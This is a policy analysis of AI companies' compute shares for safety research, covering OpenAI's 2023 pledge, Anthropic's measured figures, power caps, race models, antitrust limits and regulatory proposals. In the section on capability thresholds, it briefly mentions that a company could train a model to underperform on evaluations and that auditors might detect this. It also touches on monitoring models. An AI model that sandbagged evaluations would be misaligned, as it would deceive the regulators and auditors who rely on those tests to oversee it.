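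OpenAI's reply and the press reports could both be accurate, because the team could have received 1 or 2 percent while the company counted other teams' work towards the promised 20 percent. The evidence that Superalignment was short of compute is strong, but whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant.

### What the promise left open

OpenAI's 20 percent pledge applied only to compute it had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI was running the equivalent of about 105,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and a fifth of that is 21,000. OpenAI's compute then grew about fourfold in each of the next two years, so the same 21,000 would have been 5 percent of its compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. The true numbers could be higher, because "secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

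A pledge of a fifth of today's compute keeps more of its value under a power cap. If a company's compute grows only 12.5 percent a year, from replacing old chips, the pledged amount is still about 12 percent of the total after four years. If compute quadruples every year, the pledged amount is less than 0.1 percent of the total by then.

The timing was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. The table applies these three readings to the estimate of 105,000 H100-equivalents, using 2 percent for the first three years of the third reading. A chip-year is one H100 running for a year.

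| Reading of the promise | H100-equivalents in each of the first three years | H100-equivalents in the fourth year | Four-year total | Share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 21,000 | 21,000 | 84,000 chip-years | 5% |
| 5% every year | 5,300 | 5,300 | 21,000 chip-years | 1.2% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2,100 | 14,700 | 21,000 chip-years | 0.5% |

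If The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent refers to OpenAI's compute in 2023, that share breaks the pledge under the first two readings but not the third. The third reading would also do the least for safety. In Gan's model, what researchers learn early protects against more of the later risk, and a team that gets most of its compute in the final year does most of its learning late.

OpenAI's announcement was also unclear about who would receive the compute. Its opening lines mentioned the new team and the 20 percent together, but later OpenAI assigned the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called the team its main bet and said many other teams would contribute. In the letter to the senators, it widened the purpose to AI safety in general, which could include making current chatbots refuse harmful requests. The example company's safety compute ranged from 15 to 80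 MW depending on which jobs counted, so a similar change of definition could decide whether a company had kept its promise.

After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a plan that emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work on controlling far more powerful ones. Such testing would count towards the letter's version of the promise but hardly at all towards the original.

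OpenAI set no method for measuring progress and named nobody to check it. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so the company could still claim to be on schedule after giving the problem almost nothing for three years. Outsiders could hold a company to a promise more like "15 percent of all compute in every quarter, in H100-hours, for research with no known effect on capabilities".

### Anthropic's week in July

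Anthropic published a measured share rather than pledging one. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down together. It also said it would keep publishing such measurements, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

This figure is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all compute is lower. In the first half of 2026, between 66 and 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and internal use, depending on how much its free users cost. If that proportion also held in July, safety research took about 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute. That is close to the 5 percent Gan assumes, but the estimate counts all internal use as research, and the share was below 4 percent if some of that use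 was for other purposes.

A single week can also give an unusual result. Suppose 200 of the example company's 550 MW of research compute is running one large training job. Safety research, with 50 MW, gets 9 percent. If the job ends and the company lends those 200 MW to customers until the next one starts, research compute falls to 350 MW and the safety share rises to 14 percent, though the safety team still has 50 MW. Anthropic's 6 percent would be unusually low if a large training run was under way that week, and unusually high if the company was between runs.

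Anthropic gave a second figure, 12 percent, but news outlets disagree about what it measures. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) and Globes report that safety projects received 12 percent of the research compute that AI agents directed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research as a whole used 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute.

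The first version is more likely to be right because Infobae and Globes published it within about a day of Anthropic's post, while EconoTimes wrote more than five weeks later. But EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to research agents, which would give the company a reason to publish how much the agents already use.

If Infobae and Globes are right, agents directed no more than half of Anthropic's research compute that week, because safety research received 12 percent of the compute that agents directed but only 6 percent of the total. Those shares would also make safety research about twice as dependent on agents as the rest of Anthropic's research. Under a power cap, the same percentage cut in compute would then hurt safety research more than capabilities research, because agents, unlike people, stop working when they lose their chips.

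If EconoTimes is right, the 12 percent would be the share of Anthropic's research compute that agents directed in July, and it wouldn't measure safety work. Anthropic says Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August. Both figures could be true if agents mostly led work that needed few chips, such as writing code.

### OpenAI's shift in September 2026

In September 2026, two years after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, Mark Chen, one of the company's research leaders, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI was shifting 5 to 10 percent of its compute toward safety. That figure is the size of the change, so readers can't calculate OpenAI's total safety share without knowing the share before the shift.

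For the example company, the effect of a 5 to 10 percent shift depends on what the percentage is measured against. Moving 5 to 10 percent of all its compute from capabilities research to safety research would give safety another 50 to 100 MW, bringing it to 10 to 15 percent of the total. With flat compute and an elasticity of one half, this would slow capabilities progress over the 18-month period by 1.0 to 2.1 months. If the percentage applied only to research compute, safety research would gain 28 to 55 MW and the delay would be 0.5 to 1.1 months. If 5 to 10 percent were instead safety's total share after the shift, a company that already gave safety 5 percent might not have to move anything.

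Monitoring could account for part of the shift. If the example company used OpenAI's new monitoring system on a quarter of its capabilities research, the system would take 25 MW, half the lower figure of 50 MW. If OpenAI counted monitoring as safety, its alignment researchers may have gained much less than 5 percent.

OpenAI also had spare chips that month. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Chips that would have trained those models could go to safety researchers without slowing any other project, so Chen's figure is weak evidence of the share OpenAI would keep giving to safety once training resumed.

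### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published essays about slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and it was moving more than 100 others.

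None of these measures is a compute share, and their effect on safety compute depends on who used the chips instead. Suppose the example company postponed a 200 MW training run for six weeks. If its safety team got the 200 MW, the extra compute would equal what the team normally uses in 24 weeks. If other capabilities researchers used the power for their experiments, the company would start training in January with better methods, which would make up for part of the delay.

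Moving people to safety work has a similar limit. The new safety staff bring experience of large training runs, but not necessarily the chips they used. If Anthropic moved people without moving chips, each safety researcher would have less compute than before, which matters more now that one researcher can direct many agents.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It adds that the company's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The newsletter concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the disclosure is evidence that the delay was real, but it doesn't show how much capabilities research slowed. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, and the newsletter argues that the products that bring in sales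 arrived on time.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own.

Waiting 14 days to use each new model would delay progress only slightly. Global News reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as without it. Losing all AI help for 14 days would therefore delay progress by about a week. The delay should be shorter than that, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Six new models in 18 months would add up to less than six weeks of delay, compared with about nine weeks for moving 100 MW to safety research under a power cap. With a 60-day wait,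 the delay would be at most about a month for each model.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's capabilities researchers must keep using an older model for two weeks after each new one, while researchers on alignment, security and other safety work can use the new model during that time. Safety researchers then get more from each chip-hour with the same share of compute, so a compute disclosure would not show the benefit.

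OpenAI's essay does not mention a compute share either. Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and want companies to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would test mainly whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI promised an amount of compute for safety research in 2023, but these conditions apply to the models, so a company could meet them whatever share of its compute goes to safety. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details matter a great deal, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

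Globes reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call for a coordinated slowdown. Their support does not commit xAI or Google DeepMind to giving a share of compute to safety.

### The figures side by side

The table lists the compute figures for the two companies.

| Figure | Period | Base | What it describes | Who gives it |
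|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Four years from July 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023 | A promise for superintelligence alignment, later for AI safety in general | OpenAI |
| Nowhere near 20% | July 2023 to May 2024 | Compute secured by July 2023 | What the Superalignment team received | Kahn's anonymous sources |
| 1–2% | The Superalignment team's lifetime | OpenAI's compute | What the team received, on the oldest hardware | The New Yorker |
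| About 6% | 13–20 July 2026 | Research compute | Safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation | Anthropic |
| About 12% | 13–20 July 2026 | Probably research compute directed by AI agents | Safety projects | Anthropic, as Infobae and Globes report it |
| 5–10% | September 2026 | OpenAI's compute | A shift toward safety from an unknown starting point | Mark Chen of OpenAI |

Measured against total compute, Anthropic's 6 percent is a larger share than the 20 percent OpenAI promised. Anthropic's figure was about 4 percent of its total compute in July 2026. If OpenAI had kept its promise on the most generous reading, and spent nothing more on safety, safety research would have had about 1.2 percent of the company's compute at the end of 2025.

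The two companies may also count different work as safety. Anthropic left out work that advanced safety and capabilities equally, while OpenAI's letter covered safety efforts across the company, which could include such work. Their figures could therefore differ even if they used the same base and period.

The figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. The 2023 figure is a promise, Kahn's sources described what they had seen at work, and Chen spoke for the company that made the shift. Anthropic's 6 percent is the most useful of the six because it was measured over a stated week and against a stated base, though the company did its own counting and decided what qualified as safety.

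Anthropic's figure would be easier to interpret if the company repeated the measurement with the same rules. A second figure from a week in early 2027 could show whether the company also moved chips to safety work when it moved people there in the autumn.

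## Would a company keep to a fixed share while rivals did not?

A company could probably keep a small safety share whatever its rivals did. It would struggle to keep a large one alone, because it would fall behind and have to explain why to customers and investors. A power cap makes it harder to act alone, but easier to keep a promise that rivals have also made.

### Two companies under a cap

Suppose the example company has one rival with the same 1,000 MW, divided in the same way, and neither can get more power. If the example company moves 100 MW from capabilities research to safety research and the rival doesn't, the example company finishes the 18-month development period about 2.1 months after the rival. If both move 100 MW, both finish about 2.1 months later than planned and neither gains on the other. Both may prefer that outcome to racing, but each can gain a lead by leaving its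 chips where they are while the other moves 100 MW.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies competing for one large commercial prize, where each month of head start raises a company's odds of winning by about 8 percent. A 2.1-month lead for the rival would cut the example company's chance from 50 percent to about 46 percent. The 8 percent is an assumption about how strongly markets reward speed, which Gan chose so that three competing companies in the model would each put half of their compute into capabilities research. If markets rewarded speed twice as strongly, the example company's chance would fall to 42 percent.

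### When only some companies have a cap

The table below varies which companies have a cap. Its entries are inferred from Gan's equations, since nobody has observed companies in these positions. An uncapped company's compute doubles every six months, a capped company's stays flat, and both start with equally good models. At full speed, the uncapped company needs 18 months and the capped one about 32.

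| Who has a cap | Delay if the example company commits alone | Its chance of winning before | Its chance of winning after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 1.3 months | 50% | 48% |
| Both companies | 3.7 months | 50% | 43% |
| Only the example company | 3.7 months | 26% | 21% |
| Only the rival | 1.3 months | 74% | 72% |

Committing alone lowers the example company's chance of winning by seven percentage points when both companies have a cap, and by two when neither does. If it is the only one with a cap, it loses only five points because it was already unlikely to win, but that is a fifth of the chance it had before committing, the largest proportional loss in the table.

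A cap also makes the loss hard to reverse. Suppose both companies have a cap, and after nine of the 18 months the example company moves the 100 MW back to capabilities research. To catch up with its rival by month 18, it would need about 611 MW for that research over the remaining nine months. To get the extra 111 MW, it would have to take a quarter of the compute that serves its customers. An uncapped company could buy the extra chips instead, if it had ordered them early enough.

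The power cap also makes agreements between companies more effective. Without a cap, two companies could each agree to keep capabilities research at 40 percent of their compute, and one could then buy 25 percent more chips and return to its old pace without breaking the agreement. Under a cap, limiting the share also limits the amount of power. A company that secretly moved its 100 MW back to capabilities research would gain a lead of three or four days for each month it cheated, which leaves its rival time to notice.

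These results are weaker if a company can get around its cap, for example by renting chips as Anthropic did from xAI. Automation also weakens them. If research slowed in proportion to its compute, the cheater would gain about a week per month. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues that a one-month pause will put a company at a greater disadvantage once AI systems do all of a rival's research, because the rival could do several months' worth of work in that time. In Gan's equation, the company that paused would still be one month behind, but that month would represent a larger difference in capability.

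### Do rivals slow down too?

Formal models of AI races differ on how much one company's restraint leads its rivals to hold back. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build AI with broadly human abilities. If one firm credibly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work.

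Rivals respond less in Gan's model. If one of three companies cuts capabilities research from 50 to 10 percent of its compute, the other two cut theirs only to 46 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent, whereas it would fall to 52 percent if all three made the cut. Even if the first company almost stopped capabilities research, the others would still put 35 percent of their compute into it.

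Rivals' response to a small cut depends on the number of companies and the size of the prize. Gan compares the prize with the value each company has anyway if no catastrophe occurs. With N companies, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that value. Two companies always meet this condition, but three need a prize more than three times that value and five need one more than 15 times, so restraint spreads less easily when there are more companies.

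The prize is also the main reason why companies in the model race. A competing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay would lower cumulative risk by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is the market's sensitivity to a head start (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). For three companies the threshold is 8.3 percent a month, of which competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points. If all three slowed down together, the threshold would be only 0.25 percent, because a delay for everyone doesn't change who wins the prize.

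A safety share alone would not remove this incentive. When Gan requires all three companies to give safety research 10 percent of their compute instead of 5, they raise capabilities research from 50 to 59 percent and leave less for customers. At a 25 percent safety share, capabilities research takes the remaining 75 percent and customers get nothing, though the chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54 percent. No real company would cut off its customers, and the result depends on leaving their payments out of the model. But a shift from customers to capabilities research is plausible, and it suggests that a company could keep its promise on safety while putting more compute into capabilities.

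### Would a cap make racing companies safer?

None of these models includes a strict power cap. The closest is Gan's test in which compute doubles every 20 months instead of every six, and there competition for the prize still explains most of the difference between racing and jointly slowing down.

In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy compute and split it between safety and performance. Dearer compute makes them buy less, which resembles a cap on everyone. A developer's odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to

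S^α × P^(−θβ)

where S and P are its compute for safety and for performance. The exponents α and β measure how much each kind of work gains from compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If α and β are both one half, halving S and P raises the odds by 19 percent when θ is 1.5 and lowers them by 16 percent when θ is 0.5. A cap would therefore make companies safer only if safety becomes harder quickly as models improve. Jensen and colleagues note that there is much less research on how safety responds to compute than on how performance does.

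They also find that cheaper compute for one developer can make the race more dangerous, unless the advantage is so large that rivals cannot compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. A company that alone escaped a cap would have a similar advantage. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always speed up the race, but can also make it safer if there are few enough firms, because each can put more into safety. A cap could therefore make the race slower but less safe in an industry with only a few frontier companies.

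Companies might also hold back without any agreement if they feared disaster enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop capabilities while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leader's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, the leader races only to a chosen distance above the safe level and then waits. At intermediate risk, either outcome can occur. Faster safety progress favours waiting, so compute for safety research could make restraint easier to sustain, although firms in the model cannot change the rate of safety progress. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

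*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that players in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round.

### What companies' own rules allow

Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks used to commit it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief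 executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a contributor to the new policy who had pushed for the change writes that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise its key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Even so, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. A promised compute share would meet the same distrust.

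OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. This clause is therefore narrower than 80,000 Hours' paraphrase, in which OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does. The clause may change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

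The OpenAI clause applies to safeguards on released systems, so a rival that quietly halved its safety compute would not trigger it. OpenAI could cut its own safety compute without such a clause, unless it had promised a fixed share.

### The antitrust problem

Companies unwilling to go first could agree to slow down together, but such an agreement may break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If restricting output were the pact's only purpose, the pact would be illegal whatever its safety benefits. Otherwise the court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the pact's benefits to competition against its harms.

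According to Holland & Knight, a court would view an agreement to slow down together very differently from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. A shared safety percentage seems closer to the second kind. Under a power cap, however, every extra megawatt for safety has to come from serving customers or from capabilities research, and lawyers for an unhappy customer could point that out. An agreement to take it from serving customers would be especially risky, because it would mean less service and probably higher prices, which are the harms antitrust law exists to prevent.

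Existing antitrust exemptions help only partly. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Gan suggests treating standards for the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Amodei has asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on safety controls and outside audits. The accord does not limit speed, but Gan points out that its signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which may itself raise antitrust concerns.

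A company that sets its own share needs no exemption. It could publish that share and hope that others follow.

### The lead over China

An agreement among American companies would still leave out their Chinese rivals. ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were six or seven months behind, and that the true gap was probably about two months longer because American companies hold their best models internally for months. If Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. Following lets them train their models on a stronger model's answers (distillation), buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and adopt methods that others have already tested.

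ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on AI-driven research would noticeably shorten American companies' lead but probably not erase it. Figures from the think tank IFP imply that taking a fifth of the compute from American capabilities research would shorten the lead by about one month. American companies might regain part of that month, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new American models to learn from.

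That last argument depends on how well American companies protect their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data harvested through distillation by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China. Hiding a model's reasoning protects coding agents less well, because customers can still see the agents' actions.

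A national power cap would reduce American companies' lead more than a safety share would. If American compute stopped growing while Chinese compute doubled every year, the top American companies' 16-fold advantage in compute would disappear in four years, and the lead that comes from it would shrink by about three months a year. As their lead shrank, American companies would find it harder to justify giving up another month for safety research.

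### Reasons to commit anyway

Companies sometimes slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Pressure from staff is one reason. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. But according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement describes pressure on every company not to slow down alone. The signatures are better evidence that staff want a common rule than that they would accept their company falling behind.

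A careful company might also benefit from public opinion. 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but this does not show that customers would choose a weaker model from a company that gives a larger share of its power to safety research.

Liability could change a company's calculation more directly. In Gan's model, each of three companies counts only a third of the danger that its research adds, because the other two bear the rest. Perfect liability would make each company count all of it. The companies would then cut capabilities research from 50 to about 3 percent of compute, even while competing for the prize, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. But courts could not collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the company, so liability would work mainly through smaller accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

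Safety failures also delay training. After OpenAI found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. If the example company had to stop all capabilities research for three weeks, it would lose 0.7 months. Moving 100 MW to safety research delays it by 2.1 months over the 18-month period, so the move would have to prevent three such stoppages to make up the lost time. Moving 50 MW delays it by one month and would have to prevent two stoppages. Both numbers of stoppages are higher in practice, because a company that pauses one training run can use the chips for other experiments. Nobody has measured how many stoppages extra safety research prevents, so this argument supports a modest share better than a large one.

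## What could a government require, and in what form?

A law that covered every American company would remove most of the penalty for acting alone, because domestic rivals would have to give up compute at the same time. It would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. No government requires a safety share yet. Proposals differ on what the percentage should measure, how large it should be, when it should start and which use the compute should come from.

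### Four proposals

The oldest is a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. As Gan notes, they called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because the target applies to spending, a company could meet much of it by hiring safety staff, without moving any chips to safety research. If it applied to compute, the example company would have to give safety at least 183 MW of its 550 MW for research, more than three times what its safety team has now.

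The AI Futures Project proposes that companies reserve at least 70 percent of all compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. At the example company, customers would get at least 700 MW and safety research at least 250 MW, leaving at most 50 MW for capabilities research. These minimums would start at about the Automated Coder milestone, when companies would rather fire all their software engineers than stop using AI. The group's median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

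Dean and Larsen illustrate a slowdown with a cap on capabilities research. At their hypothetical company, capabilities compute falls from 66 to 20 percent of the total, counting customer traffic that the company later trains on. Customers get 51 percent, and the example sets no minimum for safety.

The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the estimate of America's 16-fold compute advantage, gives no percentage. It wants the government to work out which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and set risk thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to customers, new applications, safety research or defences against AI-enabled attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would write guidelines on how to divide the resources. The institute does not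 argue that anyone should shift resources this way today.

| Proposal | What it measures | Size | When it starts | What gives up compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Research budgets | At least a third for safety and ethical use | At once | Other research |
| AI Futures Project | All compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety | Automated Coder, after a pilot at 5–20% | Capabilities research |
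| Dean and Larsen's example | All compute | At most 20% for capabilities | Not stated | Capabilities research |
| Institute for Progress | Chips and staff | Not stated | When a company crosses a risk threshold | The riskiest automated research |

A company can meet a minimum for safety research by taking compute from customers, without slowing capabilities research. A maximum for capabilities research may do little for safety researchers, because the company can give the freed compute to customers, as Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company mostly does. A government that wants slower capabilities research and more safety research therefore needs both a minimum and a maximum, as in the AI Futures Project's proposal.

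### The same percentage under a power cap

Under Gan's equation, each of the three numerical proposals would delay the example company much more if its compute were not growing. The table assumes that the compute comes from capabilities research and that the period would last 18 months at full speed.

| Rule | Power for capabilities research | Delay if compute doubles every six months | Delay with flat compute |
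|---|---|---|---|
| A third of research compute for safety | 367 MW | 1.8 months | 3.0 months |
| At most 20% of all compute for capabilities | 200 MW | 5.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 50 MW, plus spillover worth 50 MW | 10 months | 22 months |

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, and it thinks a purely domestic slowdown can gain at most about that much time. Its 70 and 25 percent minimums would cause a delay of no more than a year if compute kept doubling, but almost two years if compute stayed flat. The example company could cut capabilities research from 500 MW to about 77 MW before the delay reached 12 months if compute kept doubling, but only to 180 MW if compute stayed flat.

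A legislature that chose a percentage while compute was growing fast could therefore impose a much longer delay than it intended. It could avoid this by writing the longest acceptable delay into the law and letting a regulator revise the percentage as the supply of power changed.

### Choosing a trigger

The Automated Coder milestone is hard for a regulator to observe because it depends on what companies would be willing to give up. A score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be easier to write into law. For example, a law could require a company to give safety research 25 percent of its compute once its best model reached a set score.

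The AI Futures Project suggests an index of this kind for adjusting compute shares, with some benchmarks kept private so that companies cannot train for them. Evaluators would need access to unreleased models, because a company's internal models would reach the threshold first. A company near the threshold could also train a model to underperform. The group thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on research tasks and searching the company's records.

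A single threshold also makes the safety share jump suddenly. If the rule raised the share from 5 to 25 percent, the example company would have to move 200 MW at once, and its safety team would have five times as many chips. Much of the new compute could produce little until the team found good projects for it. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of a far smaller budget unspent.

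A gradual start avoids the jump. The AI Futures Project would begin with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities research. Anthropic already gives safety about 4 percent of its compute, so this minimum would raise that share only slightly. The group would raise the minimum to about 25 percent once the rules were producing safety research without much capabilities progress.

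The new requirement would be for companies to publish, by default, the results and code of everything they ran on the required share, except code that would reveal a model's design. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors, so regulators would have less need to decide which jobs count as safety research. But researchers might avoid testing a company's newest methods on its newest models, because competitors would see the code. The AI Futures Project accepts that too much openness could make the research less useful.

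### Constant, early or rising shares

In Gan's model, using most of the safety compute early reduces the chance of catastrophe more than a constant share does, at the same cost to customers. The simplest early rule gives safety research 25.8 percent of compute until models are 30 percent of the way through the capability gain, then drops it back to 5 percent. Under this rule the chance of catastrophe is 52 percent, compared with 58 percent under a constant share of 14.8 percent.

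Progress starts slowly, so the early stage, which ends when models reach the 30 percent point, would last about 12 of the 18 months. At the example company, safety research would have 258 MW for that first year and 50 MW for the last six months. Power for customers would drop from 450 to 242 MW for the first year, then return to its original level.

Devoting power to alignment research early protects against more of the later risk. It also takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer chips at the start and its models are weaker.

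A power cap removes part of this saving, since a megawatt used in the first month supplies as much compute as one used in the last. With flat compute, Gan's equations still put the chance of catastrophe at about 58 percent under the constant share. The best two-level rule gives safety research about 22 percent of compute for 12 months and 5 percent afterwards, which lowers the chance only to about 55 percent. Giving safety research more compute early is still better, but the advantage shrinks from more than five percentage points to about three.

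The opposite schedule, a share that rises with capability, fits the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is worth more late in the period. Those of Gan's rules that also slow capabilities research do so mostly at the start, because an early delay gives researchers more time before every later level of capability is reached.

The two views differ mainly on whether alignment research becomes more productive as models improve. Gan's baseline lets capabilities research gain tenfold from stronger models, but assumes a month of safety research achieves no more at the end of the period than at the beginning. In the model, the safety share can rise relative to the customer share only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period. This also holds with flat compute.

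A threefold gain is plausible if agents take over most alignment work, since it is much smaller than the gain Gan assumes for capabilities research. It is less plausible if people still have to judge the results, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. No experiment has measured how the productivity of alignment research changes as models improve.

The schedule also affects whether companies comply. A share that rises later postpones most of the burden, and companies could lobby to cancel the increase before it took effect. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had a similar weakness, because it allowed most of the compute to come in the fourth year. A share that falls as models become more powerful would be hard to defend in public. A constant share avoids both problems, but in Gan's model it gives up some protection.

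### Fixing a share before the evidence is in

A regulator would have to choose a share without knowing how well safety research works. Gan represents this uncertainty with 13 versions of the model, which vary how productive safety research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger AI systems, and whether it also advances capabilities. Gan then compares one constant share, chosen in advance, with the best constant share for a regulator who knew which version was true.

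In the ten versions without capability spillover, the advance choice raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. If 10 MW of safety research advances capabilities as much as 2 MW of capabilities research, the increase reaches 5.9 points under the baseline limit on lost service. An informed regulator would have required more safety research in that case, because the delay is shorter and less service is lost.

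A regulator should therefore measure spillover first. Gan finds that knowing in advance whether spillover exists would eliminate the 5.9-point loss, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce the loss. Under an alternative proposal from the AI Futures Project, auditors would estimate how much a company's safety research could improve its main models, and the government would adjust the minimum to match.

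Little is lost by choosing in advance, partly because, without spillover, the productivity of safety research doesn't affect how long a given share delays models or how much service customers lose, even if compute is flat. But all 13 versions assume that compute doubles every six months, so Gan's test leaves out uncertainty about the power supply. That uncertainty matters a lot for a rule that takes compute from capabilities research, because the 20 percent maximum would cause almost twice the expected delay if companies reached a cap.

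Even if choosing the share in advance loses little, that share may not make AI safe. Under Gan's rules, the chance of catastrophe is still above 98 percent in the version where the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months.

### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework. Neither law sets how companies must divide compute between alignment and capabilities research. The Institute for Progress points out that both laws cover models a company uses only internally but don't require disclosures specific to automated research.

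SB 53 could still make a voluntary promise more binding. If a company wrote a safety share into its framework, it would have to keep to that share until it published a revised framework and explained the change. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute accounts in the same framework at first, then move them to a channel with stronger liability, such as financial reports.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. At the price Anthropic pays xAI, $1 million would rent about 20 H100-equivalents for a year, while doubling the example safety team's compute would take 45,000.

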